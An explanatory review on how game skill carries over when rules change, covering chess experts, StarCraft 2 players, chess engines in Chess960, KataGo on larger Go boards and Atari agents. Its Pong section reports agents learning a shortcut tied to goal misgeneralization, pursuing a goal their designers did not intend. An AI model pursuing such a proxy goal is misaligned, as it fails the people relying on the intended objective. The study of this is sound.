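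When Bilalić and colleagues gave the smothered-mate position to players below candidate master, with both solutions available, all of them missed the shorter one. Among the experts, the more skilled players were less hindered by the familiar solution, as the similarity account would predict. Practised patterns can block better ideas, consistent with the over-adaptation account, but contrary to that account, experts were not the most affected, at least on these problems.

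### A video game that changed its rules

The chess experiments kept the rules fixed. Thompson and colleagues studied a real change of rules that affected thousands of hours of practice in StarCraft 2, a video game in which two players simultaneously gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other in real time. Its developers change it often. On 12 March 2013 they released the expansion Heart of the Swarm, which added seven new kinds of unit, made new tactics possible and weakened many old strategies. Even players who ignored the new units had to deal with opponents who used them.

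The game automatically records every action in a file, and players donated these files for research. Thompson and colleagues used 19,312 games from 32 players, fitting one trend line to each player's games before the expansion and another to those after it. They then compared the two lines' predictions for the first game after the expansion. If the expansion had hurt a player, the later line's prediction would be lower.

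The researchers found no significant average loss in performance, which they measured on a scale from 1, the lowest league of online play, to 8, professional level. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from −0.36 to 0.095 of a league, which makes a large average loss unlikely. Players with more experience did not lose noticeably more or less than others, but with only 32 players, the study could reliably detect only a strong relationship, so it is weak evidence on whether the expansion hurt experts more.

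Players can also make a bigger change themselves by switching "race". Before each game they choose one of three races, each with its own units, buildings and ways of producing an army. Most people seldom play any but their favourite. Thompson and colleagues found 18 players who had played at least 30 games with a race other than their usual one, and analysed 14,625 of their games.

Players who switched race performed about 0.26 of a league worse. This loss shrank by about 0.12 of a league for every 1,000 games of experience, so it would disappear after roughly 2,000 games. This weakly favours the similarity account. When the researchers counted only one-on-one games against automatically matched opponents as experience, the benefit of experience was no longer significant, although that version of the model fitted the data less well.

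The players also decided for themselves when to switch. Those who expected to do badly with another race could avoid switching, and the analysis left out anyone who did. A forced switch could therefore cause a larger drop in performance than the one measured.

A more basic limitation is that the study measured speed, not the quality of strategy. The researchers calculated each player's score from the average delay between moving the view to a new part of the map and taking the first action there. This delay predicts skill well in StarCraft 2, where quick players have a large advantage. But a player could click just as fast after the expansion while building an army that the new units easily beat. Under the over-adaptation account, the rule change should damage this kind of strategic knowledge. The players kept their speed after the change, but the study did not measure how much worse their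 decisions became.

Counting wins would not have solved the problem because the players' opponents faced the same change at the same time, as in a Chess960 tournament.

Even the below-average players in the sample had each played for around 250 hours, so they were not beginners. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this alone explains the small losses, and suggest that StarCraft 2 players may be resilient because they are used to change. Developers constantly adjust the strength of units to keep the game balanced, so long-term players have to revise their habits many times. Chess and bridge players have much less practice at this. If this explanation is right, the small losses in StarCraft 2 would be a poor guide to how much skill players lose when a long-stable game changes.

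In one case from the same study, little skill seems to have carried over. StarCraft 2 has a similar design to the original StarCraft, but its units and mechanics differ enough that it can fairly be called a new game. Some people have played both professionally. Among 93 players, those who reported more years with the original did not perform significantly better in their earliest competitive games of the sequel. But years of play are a crude measure of skill, since one person may have played daily and another once a month, and the correlation of 0.157 is consistent with a modest benefit.

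## How do chess programs fare in Chess960 and other chess variants?

Chess programs that choose moves without looking ahead lose hundreds of rating points in Chess960. Programs that look ahead seem to lose only tens of points, and they almost certainly remain far stronger than any person. The measured loss also depends on the opponents. One network dropped from third place to fifth in a tournament against other programs, while its online rating hardly moved.

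### Why search carries over

A programmer can adapt a searching program to Chess960 by changing only the starting position and the castling code. The program can then look ahead and see, for example, that a capture loses a queen after the recapture and a check, even in a strange position. A policy network on its own cannot check its first choice this way.

Stockfish still relies on a trained network to judge the positions where its search stops. So does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's methods (Chess Programming Wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). The network may misjudge an unfamiliar position, but the search will usually still find a checkmate or a lost piece a few moves ahead.

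Search helped Leela in ordinary chess, as it had helped AlphaZero. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network alone rated 2292 and the full program rated 2858. They did not repeat this comparison in Chess960, so it gives no direct measure of how much search reduces a network's loss of skill there. The available evidence compares different programs.

### A loss of 500 points

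In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters, at Chess960 on Lichess. It earned a rating of 1539 against other programs, compared with 2054 in ordinary blitz, where it also played almost entirely against programs. A player rated 515 points below an opponent can expect to score about 5%. The researchers concluded that the shuffled positions were too different from the training data for their networks to handle.

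The test does not fully support that conclusion. They had two larger networks, both stronger in ordinary chess, but tested neither in Chess960. The two ratings also come from separate pools, so some of the 515 points may reflect a difference between the scales.

### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues tested their 270-million-parameter network much more thoroughly. Before training it, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those where a player has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The tests were therefore the network's first exposure to such positions. The table shows how often its moves were legal and how often they matched Stockfish's preferences.

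| Test positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar kinds of position | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles, unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Positions from ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
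| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network still followed the rules well in the unfamiliar puzzles. It made only four illegal moves, all attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay in place because it shields the king from attack. It handled pins correctly in the other 338 cases.

The network also solved unfamiliar puzzles nearly as well as familiar ones, completing 54.7% of them from start to finish, compared with 58.8%. Puzzles are a favourable test, though, because Lichess selects positions where only one move is good. In the unfamiliar positions from ordinary games, the network matched Stockfish's choice of move about half as often as usual. Some of these differences may not matter, since a player with three queens often has many ways to win.

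In Chess960 starting positions, the network's first move matched Stockfish's first choice 23% of the time and was among its top three 52% of the time. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and only about 12 excluding single-square pawn moves, which both programs rarely choose. Picking at random from 12 moves would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and land in its top three 25% of the time. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in 89% of positions, but this is weaker evidence of skill because a random pick would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

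The network also varied its first move much less than Stockfish. In 72% of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares. Stockfish's two most frequent first moves accounted for only 31% of positions. The network seems to have kept opening habits from ordinary chess, while Stockfish fitted its move to the position.

In the artificial positions full of knights, nine in ten of the network's moves were legal but almost none were good, so a network can evidently follow the rules even in positions where it plays badly.

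### From third place to fifth

To measure strength over whole games, Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Stockfish still searches at these levels, but random noise makes some of its decisions worse. Each pair played 100 games, with colours split evenly. The network scored 61% in ordinary chess, finishing third of six, and 36% in Chess960, finishing fifth.

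The network's rating fell from about 105 points above the average of its five Stockfish opponents in ordinary chess to about 132 below it in Chess960, a relative loss of nearly 240 points. The opponents are a fairly steady baseline because their strength relative to one another hardly changed. The gap between the strongest and weakest was 458 points in ordinary chess and 467 in Chess960. If all five became weaker by the same amount in Chess960, the network's total loss was larger than its relative loss.

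The network did not play the openings in these games. The ordinary games began from a standard catalogue of openings, and in Chess960 full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for both sides. The network therefore played worse in Chess960 even after the pieces had had time to develop. Skipping the opening may partly explain why its loss was smaller than the 515 points in the test by Ruoss and colleagues, whose network had to find its own opening moves. Their network was also thirty times smaller.

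### Why did the Lichess rating not fall?

On Lichess, the same network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Each rating has a margin of about 50 points, so the two are indistinguishable.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the human opponents got worse too. Stockfish plays both games by searching, whereas people rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If the network and its opponents lost about the same amount of skill, the network's rating would not change. This is plausible because experts do about 200 points worse on problems outside their own openings. But many of the network's opponents on Lichess were programs. The people with ratings like the network's are average club or online players, who know far fewer opening moves than masters and so have less knowledge to lose when the pieces are shuffled.

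Another possible explanation is that the network met different opponents in the two games.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's rating | 1550 | 1571 |
| Lichess players with a lower rating | 48.5% | 42.9% |
| Games against people | 14% | 57% |
| Average rating of opponents | 1572 | 2041 |
| Wins, draws, losses | 24%, 41%, 35% | 23%, 14%, 63% |

The network played mostly against programs in ordinary chess but mostly against people in Chess960. This could have raised its Chess960 rating, because the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues rated almost 600 points higher against people than against programs under the same rules. If a rating rose in proportion to the share of human opponents, going from 14% to 57% would add about 250 points, enough to hide the entire loss in the tournament. This calculation is only an illustration, since the 600-point gap was measured on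 a much stronger network and ratings may not rise proportionally.

The network's Chess960 rating of 1571 also seems inconsistent with its results. It scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally correspond to a rating of about 1890. The explanation may be that its opponents included two very different groups, people and programs. If the people averaged 1570, like the network, the programs would have to average about 2660 for the overall average to be 2041. The network would then take half the points from the people and almost none from the programs, for a total of about 29%, close to its actual score. Its rating would depend almost entirely on games against people. Mészáros and colleagues do not separate the results by type of opponent, so this is a guess.

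The two ratings are also on different scales. A rating of 1571 in Chess960 puts someone ahead of a smaller share of players than 1550 does in ordinary chess. The ordinary rating comes from bullet games, in which each player has only a minute or two, and the researchers don't report a time limit for the Chess960 games.

Both explanations may be partly right, and both are consistent with the large loss that Ruoss and colleagues found against programs. To tell the explanations apart, the same people would have to play the network in both games at the same speed. If people lose as much skill as the network, its score against them should stay about the same.

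### Horde changes the goal too

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in a Horde tournament, but had no way to give it the rule that Black wins by capturing all of White's pawns. It played five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, whose programmers had supplied the rules of Horde, and came last with 15% of the points.

About 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, compared with 99.4% in Chess960 and 99.9% in ordinary chess. The small differences between these rates become large over a whole game. If each move carried the same independent risk, it would attempt at least one illegal move in 3% of ordinary games lasting 40 moves, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games. A searching program with correctly written rules does not attempt illegal moves.

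Mészáros and colleagues were surprised that the network won any Horde games. They report that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and they infer that it partly adapted to the new goal by learning that captures help. The figure for Black appears to be a mistake. Their results table shows that the network lost 205 of its 250 games as Black, and no Horde game was drawn. That leaves 45 wins as Black and 76 in total, which matches the overall score of 15%.

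The corrected figures weaken the case that the network adapted. It won 12% of its games as White and 18% as Black, but Black had the advantage throughout the tournament, winning about 58% of all games. Capturing pieces is also usually good in ordinary chess, so a network could do it in Horde without adjusting to the new goal.

On Lichess, the network's Horde rating was 1178, better than only 8% of players, even though 76% of its 50 games were against people. A large enough loss of skill is visible even when most opponents are human.

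### What Stockfish lost and recovered

Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions with a formula written by human experts. The developers then added a small network that had learned from the program's evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network made the program more than 80 points stronger in ordinary chess. It seems to have helped much less in Chess960. On the computer-chess forum where Nay Lin Tun (2020) posted *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, another user wrote that the network had added almost nothing to Stockfish's strength in that variant.

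In Chess960 a bishop can start in a corner, where its own pawn may shut it in. Bishops never start there in ordinary chess. The developer Vizvezdenec (2021) explained in *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058* that Stockfish's network missed this pattern because it had not trained on Chess960 games. The developers added a correction from the old handwritten formula to the network's estimate. Later that year, they reported that version 14 was about 90 points stronger in Chess960 in fast games, but they did not say how much of this came from better judgement of shuffled positions.

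A change to the network in July 2022 provides the best measurement. The developers added positions from double Chess960, in which each side's pieces are shuffled separately, to the training data. They then played the new version of Stockfish against the old one. The results in Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* give these gains:

| Game | Gain in fast games | Gain in slower games |
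|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | 30 points | 16 points |
| Double Chess960 | 55 points | 41 points |

In ordinary chess the gain was only one to four points. The developers also changed the training method, but that change alone should have helped in ordinary chess too. Most of the gain in the shuffled games therefore probably came from the new data, and it roughly shows how much weaker the program had been at those games without such data.

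The program lost more skill when the positions were stranger and less when it had more time to look ahead, as one would expect if search makes up for poor judgement. The comparison by thinking time is less clear, because 81% of the slower Chess960 games ended in draws, against 68% of the fast ones, and draws shrink rating differences. The figures are also minimum estimates of the loss, since some weakness may have remained after the new training. Even so, they are far below the 240 and 515 points that the networks without search lost.

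Stockfish has included this broader training since version 15.1. Chess960 is therefore no longer out of distribution for the program, and its recent Chess960 results no longer show how well skill from ordinary chess carries over.

### Engine tournaments

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the main competition for chess engines. Stockfish has won 12 of its 13 regular events in Chess960 or double Chess960 since 2019. In the most recent final, in spring 2026, it beat Torch with 21 wins, 21 draws and 8 losses. It failed to win only in March 2021, when its network had not yet been trained on Chess960. KomodoDragon won that final by two wins to one, with 47 draws. Such a narrow result may be luck, and Stockfish had won the previous event with a network that also lacked this training.

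Leela's results in that previous event, in November 2020, are more informative about transfer. Another poster on Nay Lin Tun's thread quoted a Leela developer as saying that the network was not adapted to Chess960 and was "still clueless" about its castling rules. For example, it could not tell which of the opponent's rooks could still castle. Leela nevertheless reached the final without losing a game, then lost to Stockfish, which won eight games and drew 42.

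Stockfish scored 58% in that final. A few weeks earlier, it had scored 54.5% against Leela in the final of the ordinary championship. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Stockfish also had a gap in its training, so both programs may have lost strength, which a match between them could not show. One forum poster estimated that older Leela networks performed more than 50 points worse in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. Another pointed out that Leela drew all six games with Ethereal, a program it would normally beat by about 200 points. A lead of that size predicts between four and five points out of six, and Leela scored three, but six games are too few to settle the matter.

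Leela and Stockfish are no longer fully independent examples of trained systems. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021), in June 2021 Stockfish began using a network trained on Leela's data. If that data leaves out some kind of position, both programs may misjudge it.

### People against engines

Grandmasters played a few short matches against programs when Chess960 was still new. In 2004 Levon Aronian drew both games against The Baron, a Dutch program, in the first such match. In 2005 Peter Svidler, then the Chess960 champion at the annual tournament in Mainz, beat The Baron by 1½ to ½, and the program Shredder beat Zoltán Almási 2–0. Altogether the grandmasters scored 2½ points from six games, which are too few to show whether Chess960 helped them. The programs were also far weaker than today's.

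After watching TCEC games, Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has written extensively about chess engines, wrote in *Chess960 superhumans!* (2021) that the gap between people and engines felt "even higher" in Chess960 than in normal chess. His example was a game between two lesser-known engines, Vajolet2 and SlowChess Blitz. White put its pieces in the centre, much as a strong human player would. Black pushed an edge pawn on its second move, moved a knight to the opposite edge, and then weakened the squares around its own king.

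Sadler expected White to be much better, but analysis showed that Black was fine. Black's queen protected the weakened squares from its unusual starting square, and the king could still escape by castling to the far side of the board, which it did at move 16. Sadler doubted that he would have thought of any of Black's moves. His account suggests that people might do worse in Chess960 because they apply principles from ordinary chess, such as control of the centre, when the arrangement of pieces requires something else.

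This is an informed opinion from watching games, not a measurement. A move can surprise a grandmaster without being better than the one the grandmaster would have played, and this game ended in a draw.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also developed chess engines, offers somewhat firmer evidence. In *Firscher was right about FischerRandom*, he counted nine decisive games among the first 12 played at a slow time limit at an elite Chess960 event in February 2024. In another, the players agreed to a draw although one of them was winning. In many games, one side was winning by about move ten, which he blamed on the difficulty of finding good opening moves without preparation, not on White's initial advantage. Top engines, by contrast, still drew more of their Chess960 games than he liked. Top grandmasters therefore seem to make serious opening mistakes that engines avoid. However, twelve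 games are a small sample, and Kaufman did not compare them with ordinary chess games between the same players.

No recent match has measured the gap directly, but separate estimates favor Sadler's view. Experts do about 200 points worse on problems from unfamiliar openings, while Stockfish gained only 16 to 30 points from training on shuffled positions. If both figures applied to whole games of Chess960, the gap between experts and engines would widen by roughly 170 to 185 points. This estimate is speculative because the figures come from very different tests. Even a gap that much wider would change little in practice. An expert who trails an engine by 800 points can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, which would fall to about one in three hundred.

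## What happens when the board changes size?

A trained Go program can lose hundreds of rating points on a larger board, even if it searches through possible moves. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned on boards no larger than 19×19. Its standard network still plays well on 25×25 but makes frequent mistakes beyond 30×30. A search for measurements of how much skill people lose on such boards found none, so any comparison with human experts can only be rough.

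### Networks that accept only one size

AlphaZero's network cannot play on a board of a new size, even if the change is small, as Fujita (2025) explains in *AlphaViT*. Its first layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small calculation to each point and its neighbours, but its last layers are fully connected, with a separate weight for every pairing of a point and a possible move. The simplest such layer for a 19×19 Go board, with 361 points and 362 moves (one for each point, plus passing), needs 130,682 weights. On a 21×21 board, the extra points would have no weights.

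A network can avoid this problem by using convolution all the way to its choice of move. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues used networks that rate each move from the values around a point. These networks also need a summary of the whole board to estimate who is winning, and they get it by global pooling, which reduces a board of any size to the same number of values, such as averages.

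*Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) uses a graph network instead. Each point on the board is a node linked to its horizontal and vertical neighbours, and every node uses the same rule to update its values from its neighbours' values. One extra node is linked to all the others, so information can cross the board quickly.

A network that accepts a larger board may still play badly on it. In the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, KataGo's developer explains that the network can apply the same local rules to a board of any size. But training tested whether those rules produced good moves only on smaller boards.

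### Distant stones and larger scores

A network layer that combines each point with its immediate neighbours carries information only one point further, so crossing a large board takes many layers. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's original networks, which begin with a layer that reaches two points, followed by blocks that each reach two more. With six blocks, information can travel 14 points through these layers, but the opposite edges of a 19×19 board are 18 points apart. With 20 blocks, it can travel 42 points. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a six-block network may be unusually weak around very large groups of stones because it has too few layers to cover the whole board.

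Stones can also affect each other without being connected. Under Go's ko rule, a player may not immediately retake a stone if that would repeat the position. The player can first make a threat elsewhere, so a fight in one corner may depend on the threats available in another. Strong players also prefer simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing, so even a local choice can require judging the whole board.

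Wu added global pooling inside the network to provide this wider view. When he removed most of it and trained for about two days, the program was 176 points weaker. The test games were on 19×19 boards, so they show that pooling helps on a familiar board but don't measure how much it helps on a larger one.

Averages also hide the size of the board. Suppose Black holds 60% of the points and White 40%. Black leads by about 16 points on a 9×9 board, 72 on 19×19 and 168 on 29×29, but the average is the same on all three. KataGo's network therefore receives a second version of each average, multiplied by a number that depends on the board's width, b. In the part of the network that estimates the result and the score, it receives a third:

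second version = average × (b − 14) / 10

third version = average × ((b − 14)² − 10) / 100

For widths from 9 to 19, the multiplier in the third version stays between −0.10 and 0.15. At 29 it is 2.15, and at 50 it is 12.86, so the network would have to work with values far outside its training range. This may partly explain its trouble with scores on large boards, though nobody seems to have tested this.

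### KataGo beyond 19×19

KataGo trained on every square board from 9×9 to 19×19. After the first two days of its main run, half of the games used the 19×19 board, and the rest used smaller boards, with larger ones more common. Only about 1% of games were on 9×9, but that was still roughly 40,000 of the run's 4.2 million games. A match on 13×13 therefore doesn't test how well KataGo plays on an unfamiliar size.

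Training on several board sizes matters as much as the design. Developers later trained one KataGo network for several more months on 9×9 alone. It became much stronger on that size, but KataGo's developers warn that it will no longer evaluate positions on other sizes accurately, even though its design still accepts them.

Posting as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu told a user who wanted boards of 37×37 or 52×52 that the network would "perform very poorly" on them. He later released a version that could run on boards up to 29×29. According to the KataGo release note, most networks are still very strong on these boards, especially on sizes close to 19×19, but their scores are less accurate and they may misjudge whether very large groups will survive.

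The best measurements come from a volunteer who spent over a year training a KataGo network on boards up to 50×50. In *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, Friday9i reports matches of about 400 games between this network and the standard one, in which both examined about 1,000 continuations per move.

| Board | Large-board network's lead | Standard network's play |
|---|---|---|
| 19×19 | about 25 points | Strong |
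| 25×25 | about 200 points | Strong |
| 29×29 | about 600 points | Occasional errors, such as passing too early |
| 30×30 to 40×40 | Not given as a number | Frequent errors |
| Above 40×40 | Not given as a number | Major mistakes or refusal to play, unless a person supervises |

If the lead on 19×19 reflects general strength, the standard network lost about 175 points on 25×25 and 575 on 29×29 because it wasn't trained on large boards. These are minimum estimates, because the large-board network may have weaknesses of its own. The large-board network still makes some scoring errors on boards above 37×37.

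Search preserved much less of KataGo's skill on the larger board than of Stockfish's in Chess960. One likely reason is that an empty 29×29 board has 841 possible moves, so a search of 1,000 continuations can try each barely more than once. The search has to rely on the network to pick the few moves worth exploring and to judge positions long before the game ends.

Friday9i also noticed that the standard network plays quite well on a 7×50 board, which is far longer than any board in its training but has only 350 points, fewer than the 361 of a normal board. Extra length therefore seems to hurt the network's play less than a larger total area, which brings bigger scores and leaves room for bigger groups.

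### Learning on small boards and playing on large ones

Two experiments from 2021 seem to show that programs trained on small boards can play on larger ones with little or no loss of skill. Both compared such a program with one trained on the large board, but the large-board programs were often undertrained.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv put their graph network into an AlphaZero-style search program. They trained it for three days on Othello, in which players capture lines of enemy pieces by enclosing them, using boards from 5×5 to 8×8. They trained it for two and a half days on Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, using boards up to 9×9. The AlphaZero programs it played against trained for about ten times as long on the board size used in the match.

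| Game and board | Small-board program's score against AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Othello, 16×16 | 54% |
| Othello, 20×20 | 84% |
| Gomoku, 17×17 | 100% |
| Gomoku, 19×19 | 100% |

In Go, the program trained for three days on boards up to 9×9, then scored 77.5% on 15×15 boards against an AlphaZero player that had trained on that size for ten days.

These AlphaZero players were far weaker than DeepMind's because the researchers had limited computing power and gave them a shallower network. The jump from 54% to 84% in Othello probably reflects a weaker opponent on the bigger board, not better play by the small-board program. For a steadier comparison, the researchers also tested the program against an opponent that follows a simple handwritten strategy on any board. The program scored over 75% on every size tested, up to about 20×20. This is good evidence that much of its skill carried over, though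 a simple opponent may miss mistakes that an expert would punish.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also tested programs that judged only smaller areas of the board and combined the results. On 16×16 Othello, these scored 5% and 10% against AlphaZero, while the complete program scored 54%. In Gomoku they scored 55% and 74%. The researchers conclude that Othello depends more on distant pieces, which is plausible because one move can flip pieces along a whole row. But against the simple opponent, one of these local programs did better in Othello (65%) than in Gomoku (31%), so the difference between the games is uncertain.

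Soemers and colleagues tested nine games, most of them on several board sizes. They trained a separate network for each version for 20 hours, then moved it to another version without further training. There it played 300 games against the network trained on that version. Networks moved to a smaller board usually scored below 50%, though often well above zero. Those moved to a larger board often scored above 50%, and some won every game.

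The researchers point out that games on small boards are shorter and need less computing, so networks trained on them completed more rounds of training in the same 20 hours. This advantage could hide a real loss of skill. Changes to the board's shape or the winning condition reduced performance much more than changes to its size. After those changes, networks rarely scored much above zero, even though they too could search.

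### Newer designs

Recent designs handle several board sizes more easily, but they still have difficulty playing well on an unfamiliar one. Fujita's AlphaViT uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of the board directly to any other. A single network can play Othello, Gomoku and Connect 4 on boards of different sizes. In exchange for this flexibility, the new programs often play slightly worse than standard AlphaZero, according to a reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History*. Fujita also found that training on small boards gives a network a useful start on larger ones, but the benefit came with further training.

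*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a less successful attempt, using a network that can repeat the same layers more times when a problem is larger. Its win rate fell significantly as the maps grew from 5×5 to 12×12, and extra repetitions made no difference. It also did worse than an ordinary network. The researchers suggest that longer training might have helped.

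Neural networks have trouble with distant connections even on boards of the usual size. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that adding transformer layers to an AlphaZero-style network raised its win rate from 53.6% to 60.9% in 19×19 Go, and from 50.4% to 58.0% in 19×19 Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The added layers also helped with long patterns in Go, including the circular groups that cause some of KataGo's known weaknesses.

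### How well does human Go skill carry over?

Most Go players know more than one board size. Beginners often start on 9×9, and experienced players compete on it and study its openings. Because of this practice, their results on small boards don't show what happens to skill on an unfamiliar board size.

The largest body of human data comes from the Online Go Server (OGS), which gives each player one rating for all board sizes. In *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020), the site used 9.08 million games to check whether a separate rating for each size would predict results better. The table covers games without a handicap.

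| Games | Rating used | Predicted wins for Black | Actual wins for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 9×9 only | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| 9×9 | All sizes | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| 13×13 | 13×13 only | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 13×13 | All sizes | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 19×19 | 19×19 only | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| 19×19 | All sizes | 49.4% | 49.2% |

The site concluded that the combined rating works at least as well as separate ones. But that comparison is a weak test of whether skill carries over. The site pairs players of similar rank, so the prediction is always close to 50%. If some players are much better on 9×9 than their overall rating implies and others much worse, the errors cancel out in the average. A better test would be to rate players on 19×19 games alone and check how often the higher-rated player wins on 9×9.

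Users of the site have raised other objections. In the forum thread *Proposal*, one player reported ratings of 3.7 dan on 9×9, 2.7 dan on 13×13 and 1.6 dan on 19×19. Dan are the higher amateur ranks, and a one-rank difference normally equals one handicap stone on the full board. The player also suggested that the combined rating may predict well only because it draws on more games. The gap of about two ranks between 9×9 and 19×19 is doubtful, because the player had just played almost 100 games on 9×9, mostly handicap games against weaker opponents, and had lost eight of 12 games against other dan players.

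Professional Go players rarely play on boards other than 19×19. An online archive lists over 50,000 games by Japanese professionals on 19×19 but just over 500 on 9×9, according to its page *other sizes*. Many of the small-board games come from a weekly television series. The page lists only one professional game on a board larger than 19×19, played on 21×21 in 1975.

The results of two 13×13 tournaments are weak evidence that players can rank differently on a smaller board. Ishida Yoshio won both, in 2014 and 2016, and in the second final he beat Kono Rin, a professional of the top rank (9-dan). *The Power Report (2)* (Power, 2016) quotes Ishida as saying it would be nice if all professional tournaments were 13×13. Two wins by a strong professional are too few to show that the smaller board suited him better.

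### Would people beat KataGo on a larger board?

Without measurements of human play on large boards, the best available check is whether KataGo loses enough strength to erase its original lead. Wu rated the final network of the 2019 run about 926 points above an earlier one that he described as roughly the strength of a strong professional. On 29×29, the later standard network lost about 575 points. If both figures applied to a match on that board and the professional lost no skill, KataGo would still lead by about 350 points. The professional's expected score would rise from about 0.005 to 0.12 per game.

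This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different networks and rating pools, and both are based on games between programs. The professional would probably lose some skill too, and KataGo has improved since 2019.

Above 40×40, a reversal is plausible for the standard network. If a program passes while large areas are still open, its opponent can keep playing and take them, so even a good amateur might win. The large-board network would be a much harder opponent because it avoids most of these errors.

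## Do trained game agents fail on changes that people find easy?

Programs that learned Atari games by trial and error often lose most of their score after changes that novices find easy, and the novices then usually play better than the programs. However, the researchers who showed this chose changes that most programs failed on and that people seemed likely to handle. Disguising the objects on the screen, by contrast, slows people much more than it slows a learning program.

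### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A program, called an agent, can master the game by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and comes to favour those that raise its score. Blüml and colleagues report that agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball, even when they win almost every point. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's position shows roughly how high the ball is.

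This is an example of shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots, defines it as relying on a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and failing when conditions change. More training data helps only if it includes the relevant variation, and in ordinary Pong the opponent always behaves the same way. *HackAtari* (2024) links such shortcuts to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent skilfully pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

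Blüml and colleagues revealed the Pong shortcut by changing the game. They made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, so that the paddle's position no longer matched the ball's. A widely used agent called DQN typically won ordinary Pong by 19 points, in a game that ends when one side reaches 21, but it lost by 15 against this opponent. Maps of the screen areas that influence an agent did not reveal the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that didn't use it.

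### Game modes as an early test

Many Atari games came with alternative modes to keep players entertained. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes to test whether an agent's skill carries over from one version of a game to another. They trained DQN on the default versions of four games and tested it, without further training, on nine other versions. They also trained new agents from scratch on each of the nine to see what score DQN could reach.

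The transferred agent did worse than the new copy in eight of the nine comparisons. In one mode of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, the only change from the default is that some cars speed up and slow down. The transferred agent made 15.8 crossings in that mode, compared with 29.9 for the new copy. In the other two versions of Freeway, the transferred agent's score rose early in training and then fell as it kept refining its play in the default game. Its later practice had fitted it to the default game at the expense of other versions, as the over-adaptation account predicts for human experts.

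Farebrother and colleagues didn't test people, and several of the modes are harder than the default. In one Space Invaders mode, the aliens are invisible until the player hits one. People would probably score lower in that mode too.

### The HackAtari experiment

Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They tested six agents that learn from the screen image: DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, M-DQN and i-DQN. The designs date from 2015 to 2025 and differ mainly in how they learn from the score. Each agent had learned a single game over 200 million frames, about 900 hours of play. None looks ahead through possible moves as a chess engine does.

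For the human comparison, the researchers used 15 games with one variation each. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis kept 128, excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble. The main text also mentions 134 people without explaining the difference. Either way, only about eight or nine people played each game.

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated a relative change in performance:

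change = ((M₂ − R₂) − (M₁ − R₁)) / |M₁ − R₁|

M₁ and M₂ are a player's scores before and after the change, and R₁ and R₂ are the scores of a program that presses buttons at random. In Pong, random play loses by about 20.6 points in both versions. DQN lost 86% of its lead over random play when its score fell from 19 to −15. People's lead grew by 55% as their score rose from −15.2 to −12.2.

The table lists the raw scores for people and two of the agents before and after each change. In Boxing and Pong, a negative score means the player lost.

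| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player's character is a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Player's character is Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins remain | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 |
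| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
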